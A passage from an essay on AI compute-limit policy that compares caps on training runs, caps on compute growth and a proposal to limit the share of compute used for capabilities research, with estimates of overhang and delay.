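Comparing the largest possible training run with the cap gives a rough measure of the slowdown. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month. At 20 a month, a three-month training run there in December 2025 would have used nine times as much compute as the cap allowed. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, and a three-month run there would use 24 times as much compute as the cap would then allow.

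A 24-fold jump in training compute skips more than four and a half years of permitted growth. On the slope that Whitfill's team estimated, it would let models complete tasks about four times as long, which is only about fifteen months of progress at METR's seven-month doubling time. The slope seemed to flatten for the largest models, which would make the gain smaller. Methods that work best in very large runs would make it larger, because they would become useful when the jump happened.

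In the comments on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, the reader who wanted a limit slightly faster than Moore's law argued that AI used to take a small, steady share of the world's computing power and will eventually take a large, steady share. During the transition, AI's use of computing power has to grow faster than hardware does. Making the transition at full speed risks dangerous capabilities arriving too quickly, so the reader suggested slowing the growth while still moving gradually toward the larger share.

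Someone replied that stopping people from exploiting an overhang might be easier than making AI safe on a very short timescale, so proposals that create one are worth considering. This seems right, but everything would then depend on enforcement, which becomes harder as the gap widens. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so even a cap that doubles every year falls further behind. A cap that rises by 58% would catch up with the hardware if access to computing power grew by only 15 to 20% a year, as another commenter expected.

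The jump also has a practical limit. GPT-4.5 shows that a developer can have enough chips for a very large run and still not get a clearly better product. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that a shortage of good training tasks was holding back reinforcement learning more than a shortage of chips, though it expected developers to catch up soon. The first run after a cap might therefore disappoint, with most of the jump coming over the following year as developers learned to use the larger scale. Epoch AI expected something similar even without a cap. It warned in 2025 that growth in training compute could return "with a vengeance" because companies had kept building data centres while training runs stagnated.

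### Limiting research's share of compute

A more recent proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), tries to deal with the spare hardware directly. The group, which forecasts AI development, would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave about 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and any AI systems that help with the research.

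Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Since a regulator could hardly tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions. Any improvement in capability would then help rivals as much as the company that made it. The safety share would start lower, at about 5%, while regulators worked out the details. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations, so that serving customers couldn't become a way to train models.

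This proposal is almost the reverse of a run cap, because it restricts experiments, which a run cap does not limit. Five per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 87,000 H100-equivalents. If they were used for nothing else for three months, they could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times what the GPT-4 cap would have allowed. But that would leave no compute for experiments, which account for much of the progress since GPT-4.

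A cap on research's share of compute also works differently over time from a cap on total compute. Cutting the share from half to 5% reduces research compute tenfold at once. If the company's total compute then quadruples every year, research compute returns to its old level after twenty months and keeps growing at the old rate. In Whitfill's model, such a cut would delay later capabilities by at most about twenty months. AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would also benefit capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which makes the initial cut fivefold and the recovery time fourteen months. Limiting total compute to one doubling a year has a small effect at first, but if compute would otherwise have quadrupled every year, the cut reaches tenfold after 3.3 years and keeps growing. Whitfill's model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by themselves,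 which is AI Futures Project's main worry. The group recommends aggressive limits once AI can fully automate programming.

The group concedes that its own plan, a constant share, gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, when that time is least useful. A growth cap does better here because its delay lengthens as models improve. The group would prefer a rule that limits each company's estimated risk of catastrophe, for example to 1% a month, but thinks such a rule would take longer to prepare and be easier to abuse.

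The plan keeps most chips in commercial use, but a company could turn them back to research as soon as the rule ended. AI Futures Project calls this reserved compute "dry tinder" and expects that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. It worries less about a rule in one country, which wouldn't last as long. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped, so the United States could gain at most about that much time by acting alone. A cap on American developers from March 2023 would have faced a similar limit, whatever growth rate it allowed, unless China had adopted it as well.
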